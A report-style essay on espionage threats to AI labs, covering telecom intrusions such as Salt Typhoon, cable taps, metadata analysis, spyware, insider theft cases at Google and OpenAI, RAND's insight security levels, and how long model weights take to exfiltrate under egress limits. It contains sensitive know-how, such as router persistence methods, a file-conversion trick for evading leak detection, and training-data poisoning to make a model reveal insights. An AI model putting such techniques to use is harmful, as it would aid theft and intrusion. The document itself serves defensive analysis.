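Telephone networks also accept messages from each other with too little checking. To connect calls to travellers, they exchange messages over SS7, a signalling system dating from when a few national operators ran the networks. Someone with access to it can ask where a subscriber's phone is, or falsely report that the subscriber is roaming and receive their text messages. In 2017 thieves used this to intercept bank codes and empty accounts in Germany. Such interception is illegal in most countries, but a foreign intelligence service may be able to rent access through a careless operator. In April 2025 Ofcom, the UK regulator, banned British operators from leasing out the network addresses that outsiders need for such access.

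### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into telephone and internet companies around the world. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory from agencies in 13 countries, describes the methods of hackers who partly overlap with this group. It links their operations to at least three Chinese companies that sell services to the army and the Ministry of State Security, and dates the operations to at least 2021. US officials began investigating only in the late spring of 2024, and the public learned of the campaign that autumn.

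The hackers attacked routers, which direct traffic within and between networks. They used publicly known flaws, one of them from 2018, and the agencies had seen no zero-days, so carriers could have prevented many of the break-ins by installing updates. The hackers had the patience and resources of a state, but breaking in often took much less skill than the most secretive state operations require.

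Once they controlled a router, the hackers added their own addresses to its list of allowed addresses and opened extra ports so they could return. They set some routers to send them copies of passing traffic. They also built tunnels that hid stolen data among normal traffic, and some of their actions appeared in the logs as coming from a local address. They used the private links between carriers, or between a carrier and its customers, to enter other networks. A lab that trusts traffic from its carrier's equipment is vulnerable to the same kind of intrusion.

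No public account explains step by step how the hackers got from the routers to the interception systems. These systems receive instructions and deliver intercepted calls over a network, so control of the routers and a stolen administrator's password would have helped. Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official, said in December 2024 that one administrator account at one carrier gave access to more than 100,000 routers.

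According to an FBI and CISA statement in The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps*, the hackers stole customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a limited number of people (mostly in government or politics), and copied information that police had requested under court orders. Most of the stolen records were metadata, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

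The hackers got into at least nine US telecommunications companies and dozens abroad, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The FBI later raised its estimate of the campaign's reach to more than 200 US organisations and 80 countries. It also said that about 600 organisations had been warned of a possible compromise, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026), though some of them may not have been breached.

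The hackers took metadata from far more people than had their calls or messages intercepted. Neuberger thought they had taken the content of probably fewer than 100 people's communications. Their targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then running for office. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands Answers from AT&T and Verizon on Chinese “Salt Typhoon” Hack* puts the number of people whose location and phone data the hackers could access in the millions. FDD's *New Congressional Investigation Alleges Banned Chinese Firms Never Left Domestic Networks* (2026), a think-tank brief, describes them as "nearly every American" but gives no count.

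### Whether the carriers are clean

Nobody outside the carriers and the agencies can confirm that the hackers have gone, and even the agencies disagree. In December 2024 officials said the hackers were still inside US networks, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). That month, AT&T and Verizon declared their networks secure. In 2025 Brett Leatherman, the FBI's head of cyber operations, called the hackers "largely contained" and "dormant", according to The Verge Today's *Salt typhoon telecom hackers are not actively infiltrating information*, but dormant hackers may still be able to return.

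Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said in December that he believed the Salt Typhoon hackers were "still inside" and that the agencies gave him conflicting assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025). Removing hackers from a large carrier is difficult because investigators may have to examine tens of thousands of devices, and missing one can let the hackers back in.

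The best evidence of whether AT&T's and Verizon's networks are still compromised is probably in security assessments that Mandiant, a company specialising in computer break-ins, carried out for the two carriers. Both refused to give the assessments to Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and apparently told Mandiant not to hand them over, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. Their refusal does not prove a continuing breach, since other attackers could use such reports to find weaknesses, but it leaves labs relying on the carriers' word.

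In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. On 20 November it withdrew the ruling and said it would rely on collaboration with the carriers. The FCC conceded in the withdrawal that attackers were still exploiting weaknesses, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*. CALEA still requires US carriers to maintain interception systems, but the FCC no longer reads it as a general duty to secure the networks around them.

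### Access built for one government

Critics of lawful interception have long argued that access built for one government will eventually be used by another. In 2004 and 2005, long before Salt Typhoon, unknown intruders used the interception software in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The *Washington Post* reported in 2013 that the Chinese hackers who broke into Google in 2009 had also reached a database of US surveillance orders.

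Salt Typhoon supports the argument, though less completely than people often claim. The hackers learned from the interception systems whom US investigators were watching, which they could hardly have found out elsewhere. A spy service can use this to warn its agents or feed false information through a line it knows the FBI is tapping. However, carriers keep call records for billing, and their networks must track phones' locations to connect calls, so the hackers could have stolen much of this data even if CALEA had never existed. The FBI and CISA statement also does not establish that the hackers used the wiretap systems to listen to calls.

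The government's end of the system is vulnerable too. On 17 February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and intelligence warrants (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026, *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*). The affected system held metadata from court-ordered surveillance and personal details of people under investigation. The intruders came in through an outside supplier, and news organisations reported that officials suspected China (Thomas, 2026, *FBI Warns Congress*). The FBI has not said publicly how much they took.

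An interception system therefore gives intruders two more places to attack, the carrier's system and the agency that receives the data. Removing the system would protect the list of surveillance targets and make selective wiretapping harder for an intruder, but a lab's unencrypted calls would still be unsafe on an insecure carrier.

### The links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres

Cable taps have also captured cloud traffic. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* published Snowden documents about MUSCULAR, an operation in which the NSA and GCHQ copied data passing between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Both companies at least partly encrypted connections between users and their services, but not the data they sent over private fibre links between their own data centres. An NSA slide marked the point where Google removed the encryption. According to one document, field collectors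 had sent more than 181 million new records to NSA headquarters in 30 days, including metadata and the content of messages.

The NSA could already obtain data from both companies through orders under Section 702. The taps were outside the United States, where looser rules applied, and the NSA did not have to tell either company about them. A provider that carefully examines every legal order can still lose data to a tap it does not know about.

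Google had already begun encrypting the links and sped up the work. In March 2014 it announced that it encrypted every Gmail message moving between its data centres. Yahoo finished encrypting its own links by the end of that month. Anyone tapping the fibre would then get unreadable data, along with some information about its volume and timing. Encryption removed the easiest way to copy everything at once, but it did not protect against legal orders or break-ins at the data centres.

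An AI lab could make the same mistake with model weights. If it trains or runs a model in several data centres, it has to send copies of the weights between them. An attacker who tapped an unencrypted link would capture the whole file without breaking into a server. An egress limit would not help, because the lab is moving the data over an approved connection. Encrypting every link, including those the lab or its cloud provider owns, prevents this theft unless the attacker gets the keys or can break the encryption.

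### What a year of metadata reveals about a lab

A foreign service that copied a year of carriers' records on a lab's 1,000 staff could search them on a laptop. If each person's phone produces 50 records a day, counting calls, texts and connections to phone masts, the year's total would be about 18 million records. At 200 bytes each, they would take up less than four gigabytes.

The service first has to find the staff's phones, which is easy because they spend most weekdays near the lab. Even without names, location records are rarely anonymous. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues found in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) that four points of place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of 1.5 million phone users. Analysts can then look for patterns such as these:

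| Pattern in the records | Likely meaning | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve people often call each other late at night, and one of them also calls the executives | A team and its leader | A group of friends |
| The twelve start visiting a data centre every week, and calls to a chip supplier triple | A large training run is about to start | Repairs to old equipment |
| Three engineers' phones connect to networks in Tokyo in the same week | Talks with a partner, or a new office | A conference |
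| An engineer calls a debt adviser several times, then a recruiter | Money trouble and a wish to leave | Helping a relative |

The last row is the most useful to an intelligence service that wants to recruit someone. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell tested such inferences in *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), using records shared by more than 800 volunteers. From calls to a cardiology practice, a pharmacy and a hotline for heart monitors, they inferred that one volunteer had an irregular heartbeat. Training lab staff never to discuss work on the phone doesn't prevent such inferences, because they can be drawn from records of personal calls, such as those to a doctor.

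The map of teams would still be incomplete, and some guesses would be wrong, because staff talk to each other mostly through chat services and video calls, and a phone company sees only encrypted data going to the provider's servers. The records also contain no model weights, source code or message text. Records from the lab's internet provider could show that several terabytes had moved between two data centres one night, but not what the data was. The intelligence service would know whom to approach and when, but would still need a recruit or a break-in to get any research.

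### Encrypted messaging and infected phones

The FBI had complained for years that *end-to-end encryption*, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, made investigations harder. After Salt Typhoon, the FBI and other agencies urged Americans to use only encrypted messaging apps. In December 2024, CISA published advice for senior officials and politicians, most of which also suits a lab's staff. It recommends end-to-end encrypted messaging, physical security keys instead of sign-in codes sent by text, a PIN on the phone company account, and prompt updates. For iPhones, it also recommends Lockdown Mode, which switches off features that attackers often exploit.

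End-to-end encryption protects messages from the carrier and anyone inside its network, but not from spyware on the phone, which can read them before the app encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which has infected phones through flaws in messaging software without the owner tapping anything. Such spyware can also switch on the microphone, so an infected phone in a meeting room can pick up algorithmic insights that no one wrote down. CISA warned in November 2025 that attackers were using spyware against users of messaging apps and tricking people into scanning codes that linked the attacker's device to the victim's account.

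Governments restrict spyware but have not banned it. The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in 2021, and an executive order in 2023 barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses security risks or that foreign governments have misused. In October 2025 a US judge ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. Many countries still let their police and intelligence services hack phones with a warrant. Foreign intelligence services will ignore the rules of the country they are spying on.

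Spyware is too expensive to use on everyone, since each infection risks exposing a software flaw that cost a great deal to find or buy. An attacker with the lab's metadata can choose the dozen phones most worth infecting. The owners of those phones benefit most from leaving them outside sensitive meetings and using separate devices for work. If none of the phones can access the systems that hold the model's weights, infecting one won't directly give an attacker the model.

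### The encryption warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that discoveries by AI companies threatened some of the encryption now in use. The companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. An official would not name the companies, and the government has not said which encryption methods are affected. The NSA told operators of military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, methods designed to withstand attacks from both ordinary and future quantum computers.

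The NSA called the threat significant, but a joint statement with two other US government bodies said it was not "immediate and widespread", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption*. The warning is not evidence that anyone can now read encrypted messages at will. Some experts still want quick action. Head Topics' *NSA Warning* reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely used kinds of public-key encryption, is vulnerable.

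If the weaknesses do concern such methods, traffic that a state has already recorded is at risk. When two computers connect, they typically use a public-key method to agree on a temporary key, then encrypt their messages with a faster cipher that uses this key. Someone who records the whole connection and later learns to break the public-key step can work out the temporary key and read the messages. Changing the method protects only new traffic. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later".

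How much a lab would lose depends on how long the recorded information stays useful. Weights sent between data centres in 2026 may be of little interest by the time a state can decrypt them, and recording every transfer until then would take a lot of storage. Algorithmic insights could stay useful for longer if rivals have not found them independently. An engineer's medical history or affair could still be used for blackmail decades later. Passwords in old traffic are dangerous only while they still work, so a lab should replace any that it sent over outside networks.

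For new traffic, labs can switch to connections that combine an established encryption method with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. Signal and Apple's iMessage already do this. Post-quantum methods may also have weaknesses. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a technique that a quantum computer could use against post-quantum encryption, though the threat is still largely hypothetical. Labs can further protect model weights by encrypting the file before sending it and delivering the key separately, for instance on a device that a trusted employee carries. A recording of the transfer then contains no key exchange that would unlock the file.

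The discoveries also give states another reason to spy on the labs. A new way of breaking encryption is an algorithm that might fit on a few pages, and a state that has stored years of other people's traffic could use it on all of that traffic. CBS News notes that such methods may be vulnerable to theft from the labs that find them.

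## Theft of research through people, messages and meetings

Encryption protects research while it moves between devices, but researchers also have to read it, discuss it and write it down. A state can target the researchers and the forums and rooms where they meet. The best-documented cases since 2022 concern discussions, documents and recordings from OpenAI and Google. There is no public evidence that anyone took a frontier model's weights in any of these cases.

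### Why research leaks more easily than weights

A state that is short of advanced chips can partly make up for it by stealing better methods. Between 2012 and 2023, advances in methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year, according to an estimate cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Their example of a method worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole this technique before it was published could have made all their own language models much more useful.

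Some insights are easier to steal than others. A new way of phrasing prompts fits into a few sentences, while a training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Outsiders can infer a few insights, such as having a model reason at length before it answers, from the product as soon as it is on sale. Some training tricks, however, leave no visible trace in the finished model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how much information it takes to convey, which makes the most valuable insights harder to protect. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some insights give a lab an advantage for only a few weeks, and restricting those may harm the lab more than losing them would.

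An extension of RAND's list of 38 routes to model weights covers 44 routes to research insights. The six additions are former employees, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of staff in conversation, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights. Insights can also leak through a lab's own AI tools, since a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may answer an engineer's question with material from a project the engineer is not allowed to see.

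Twenty experts assessed these routes, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. They were most worried about human intelligence, which ranges from bribery to a careless chat at a conference. They also thought even amateurs could use several routes, including former employees, exposed passwords and misconfigured systems. These routes work because of the lab's own mistakes, so it can close many of them cheaply.

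### RAND's five levels for insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined five *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5, which use the same attacker classes as the security levels for model weights. Each ISL includes the measures from the weight level with the same number and adds others.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private test versions of AI models, intrusion detection | Minimal |
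| ISL2 | Individual professional hackers | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, security training, exit procedures | Minimal |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments, labelled documents, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Most standard state operations | Two-person access, soundproof rooms, radio shielding, travel rules, reporting of relationships | Changes how the whole organisation works |
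| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Isolated buildings, government-style clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site | Security comes before keeping systems running |

Compartments become stricter with each level. At ISL2, a team keeps sensitive work to itself. ISL3 requires a list of authorised people for each compartment, which the sign-in system enforces. At ISL4, encryption and the operating system separate the compartments, so even an administrator in one cannot read files in another. A spy who gets a job at the lab would then reach only one area of research. ISL5 bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This seriously hampers AI research, because progress often comes from combining ideas from different areas.

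To calibrate the levels, the team compared the experts' estimates of each class of attacker's capability with their estimates of how well the defences would work. It then adjusted the levels that the resulting "gap scores" showed to be too weak or too strong. Some weaknesses remain in the final version. SL2 requires labs to keep weights off laptops, but they can hardly do the same with insights. Planted employees are still difficult to detect at ISL4, and the clearances at ISL5 are an imperfect remedy. A lab may also need government help to reach the top two levels, and secure buildings can take years to plan and build.

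Some of the experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states. The discovery of a recording device at OpenAI in 2026 supports the intelligence experts' concern about meetings, although soundproofing would not have stopped a microphone inside the room.

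### The OpenAI forum breach

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The public learned of the theft more than a year later from a *New York Times* article, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The article relied on two anonymous people familiar with the incident.

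OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a staff meeting in April 2023. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. They took the hacker for a private person without known links to any foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security and did not report the breach to the FBI or other law enforcement.

That reasoning has two weaknesses. The FBI might have been able to check whether the hacker had foreign ties, but OpenAI did not ask it to. And a private thief can sell what he steals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that someone without the chips or staff to use an insight may pass it to a state that has both. There is no public evidence that this happened, but nobody has published a list of what the hacker read, so outsiders cannot estimate the damage.

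Some employees feared that China or another adversary could steal OpenAI's technology in the same way, and asked how seriously the company took security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager who worked on the safety of future AI systems, wrote to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Aschenbrenner said the company had accused him of leaking other information, but that its real motive was political. OpenAI denied firing him over his security concerns and disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

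Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the newspaper in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest designs would probably not do great harm to society. She was referring to the models of that time, which were far less capable than those of 2026.

### Linwei Ding and Google's documents

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the supercomputers that train its AI models. He uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. His indictment of March 2024 describes how he copied text from Google's documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. This helped him avoid detection, probably because security software looks for known confidential files and the PDFs were new. ISL3 includes controls on copying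 and pasting, which address this kind of theft.

The first indictment covered more than 500 files, and a new one in 2025 covered more than 1,000. They came to about 14,000 pages, and 105 documents formed the core of the case, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies*. The files described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They would help someone build a supercomputer for training models but did not contain a model.

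A few months after the first uploads, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. In one of its documents, the company claimed experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used Ding's identification card at Google so that he appeared to be in the office.

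Google found Ding's year of uploads almost eight months after the last one. According to the indictment, it noticed in early December 2023 that he had uploaded files to a second personal account from China. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Later that month he downloaded the files from the earlier uploads to his personal computer. On 29 December Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his network records only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads there.

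Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that Google and the prosecutors were turning workplace rules into criminal law (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice presented the verdict as proof that he had acted for China's benefit (*Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

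The judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions in August. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, and Chhabria found too little evidence of this for the period from May 2022 to April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government programme for attracting technology talent only later in 2023. The evidence showed that the theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The trade-secret convictions stand for now.

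On 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria exceeded the zero to six months suggested by the sentencing guidelines because he thought they understated how serious the theft was. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500 (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, and he is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

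The case is weaker evidence of Chinese state espionage than the January verdict suggested, but it is strong evidence about how well companies defend against insiders. A disorganised employee without proven state support took documents for a year despite one of the world's most experienced security teams. A trained agent would probably not have given a public talk about his company.

### The recording device at OpenAI

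At the end of September 2026, staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Someone had concealed it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the television, according to Hindustan Times' *No spy story*. Executives used the room to discuss technical research, product plans and partnerships. The device was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a memory card and a detachable camera sensor, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Hobbyists can buy such boards for under $20.

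OpenAI examined the device, identified an employee as a suspect, and called the FBI. On 9 October (8 October according to The National), agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. OpenAI fired him the same day. Prosecutors say he planted the device around 28 September. They also have security-camera footage that reportedly shows him planting one on 5 October, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

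Alfozan is charged with using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or acting for a foreign state, and in November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had done either or had stolen trade secrets. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has nevertheless said the case has national security implications.

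Prosecutors say that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. They also claim that he made transcripts with AI, sorted them by date and subject, and uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). A prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. An engineering lead would handle some such material in his job, so having it does not prove theft.

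Investigators also found that Alfozan had asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and with HUMAIN, a Saudi state AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that he had exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. These contacts would fit either a recruited spy or an engineer looking for his next job. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyers told the court that electronic devices found at his home monitored heating, water use and the cat's litter box.

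Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay any amount, which would have left Alfozan with little to lose by fleeing. In November, Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, Tse said that there was "no spy story" to discuss at that point. Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke the release, and it scheduled a hearing for 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

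OpenAI says it has no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data. Recorded meetings can be valuable without any of these, because executives discuss which research worked, what the company will do next and who its partners are. Their transcripts are also small enough to send quickly. If all 540 recordings were an hour long, the transcripts would total about 30 megabytes and take four minutes to send under an egress limit of one megabit per second.

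### Applicants under false names

Spies can also apply for jobs at AI labs. In a filing before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the filing and mentions that US prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking staff of Palantir, a data analysis company.

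North Korea has shown how well false applications can work. Its technology workers apply for remote jobs with stolen American identities. The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice keeps it running so that the worker can control it from abroad and appear to be in the country. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had kept such laptops at her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her operation had helped workers get jobs at more than 300 companies. The workers mainly wanted wages, but an applicant who gets through the same checks at a lab could read its internal documents from the first day. Meeting every new employee in person and checking identity documents would stop most attempts of this kind, but not a real engineer who applies under his own name while working for an intelligence service.

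### How the labs watch their own staff

OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and since August 2025 its head of corporate security has been Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI has also closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separated private meeting rooms from public ones. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs watching for threats from its own employees. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. At Meta, most staff cannot enter the building of its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Constantin takes these details from a *Financial Times* investigation that partly relied on anonymous sources. They show that the companies take the threat seriously, but nobody outside them has tested how well the measures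 work.

Pre-hire checks would probably not have stopped Ding or raised suspicion about Alfozan. Both were permanent residents who had lived in the United States for years, and Alfozan had degrees from MIT and Berkeley. Ding started copying files about three years after he joined Google. Background checks are better at exposing false identities and known ties to a foreign intelligence service than at predicting what an employee will do later.

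Monitoring behaviour can catch later changes, such as large uploads or searches unrelated to someone's work, but it also flags innocent people. Suppose that a lab has 3,000 employees, three of whom are spies, and that its monitoring detects 90 per cent of spies and wrongly flags one per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 33 people, about 30 of them innocent. The lab needs investigators who can clear people quickly and discreetly, rather than dismissing everyone flagged. Former intelligence officers may be useful for this.

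### What the precautions cost

Treating nationality as a warning sign is an easy mistake to make. Federal and California law prohibit OpenAI from turning people away because of their nationality, and a ban would also keep out many top researchers. By some measures, China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers, according to The Star. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said in 2024 that the company needed the best people and would have to manage the risks that came with them.

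Even without a ban, suspicion can drive people away. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, and several of its cases against academics collapsed. In a study published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The survey covered universities rather than AI labs, and people who think about leaving may not go. Still, an engineer who leaves the United States for China because of suspicion legally takes years of knowledge with them, which may harm a lab more than a theft would.

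Compartments slow research less visibly, because a researcher who cannot see a neighbouring team's work may repeat its failed experiments or miss an idea that would have solved a problem. The experts in RAND's workshop generally agreed that strict security was needed and that it would have substantial drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the benefits would justify those drawbacks for a particular company. Secrecy also makes it harder for staff to raise concerns about safety, because a warning to outsiders can look like a leak. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers at ISL2, well before it calls for formal compartments.

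Travel rules are among the most intrusive measures. RAND suggests strict policies on international travel at ISL4 and stronger restrictions at ISL5, since foreign services can approach or search employees more easily abroad. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information there. Soon afterwards, *The Information* reported that some employees of the Chinese lab DeepSeek could not travel freely because its parent company was holding their passports. Such limits make it harder for foreign services to meet researchers, but they also keep researchers away from conferences where they could learn about other people's work.

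## Copying a model: theft of the weights and distillation

A state can copy a frontier model by stealing the weights file and running the model itself, or by distillation, which means asking the model millions of questions and training another model on the answers. Stealing the weights requires a serious break-in, and nobody has publicly confirmed one against a leading closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private). Distillation requires only customer accounts, and US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale.

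### Getting in and reading the file

A thief who wants the weights has to get into a system that holds them, read the file, move it out and run it somewhere else. Blocking any one of these steps is enough to stop the thief, but a lab can't know in advance which defence will work, so it needs one at each step.

Attackers can reach a model's weights through stolen passwords, forged access tokens, software flaws and recruited staff. A lab can reduce all of these risks by keeping few copies of the weights and giving few people and programs access to them. This is harder on rented computers, because customers of a hosting service often share machines. According to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), researchers from the security company Wiz broke out of their own accounts at three services that host AI models, Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI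 Core, and reached other customers' models, data and code. Many such services separate customers with containers, which are software partitions on a shared machine, but Wiz considers these too weak a barrier. The three companies fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them.

Even if the lab encrypts the stored file, the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of the AI chips while the model runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) argues that this leaves a model more exposed in use than in training. A finished model sits unchanged for long periods in many data centres, some of which belong to other companies, while weights in training change constantly and stay in a few tightly managed clusters.

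*Confidential computing* narrows this gap by using chips that seal off a running program so that even the cloud operator's software cannot read it. On recent Nvidia chips, it encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the AI chips. It also stops unauthorised programs from reading the AI chips' memory but does not encrypt that memory, so someone with physical access to the hardware may still get the weights. Jain and colleagues put the slowdown from this protection at 10 to 20 per cent and report that most models run without it. They propose scattering the weights around the chip's memory so that a thief who copies the raw contents cannot easily put them back in order. They aim only to make theft harder, and they concede that the method fails against an attacker who controls the server's operating system.

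### How long it takes to move a model out

Once a thief can read the weights, the lab's best remaining protection is the size of the file. The time needed to move it out is:

time = (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ (compression ratio × leak rate)

A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At a leak rate of one megabyte per second, eight times the one-megabit limit in earlier examples, stealing it takes about 23 days. If the thief first compresses the file to a tenth of its size, the theft takes 2.3 days.

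Kimi K3, a current model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Moonshot has published the weights, so there is no need to steal them, but a closed model of the same size would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

| Model and leak rate | No compression | 4-fold | 16-fold | 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
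| 1 trillion parameters, 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 6 days | 35 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters, 0.1 megabytes per second | 231 days | 58 days | 14 days | 2 days |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, 1 megabyte per second | 65 days | 16 days | 4 days | 16 hours |

An egress limit has to leave room for the answers that customers pay for. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users that comes to three terabytes a day, which is more than the size of the trillion-parameter model. A lab that popular would need about 35 megabytes per second for its whole service, so it could not set the limit at one megabyte per second.

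The lab can instead set a limit for each machine. If a thousand servers share those 35 megabytes equally, a thief who controls one server would need nearly two years to send out two terabytes, even using its entire allowance, but a thief who controls all of them would need 16 hours. Limits on single machines therefore work only if the lab can also keep an intruder from spreading to other machines.

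Pictures and video make low limits harder to keep. Brown and colleagues estimate that one image a day adds 50 times as much data as the ten pages of text, and half an hour of video 37,500 times as much. They suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model separate from those that send finished media to users. The language model then needs to send only text, so its limit can stay low.

Approved links between data centres need their own controls, because a limit on customer traffic does not cover them. Such a limit does not stop an employee from walking out with a storage device either, so RAND's higher security levels also control physical access.

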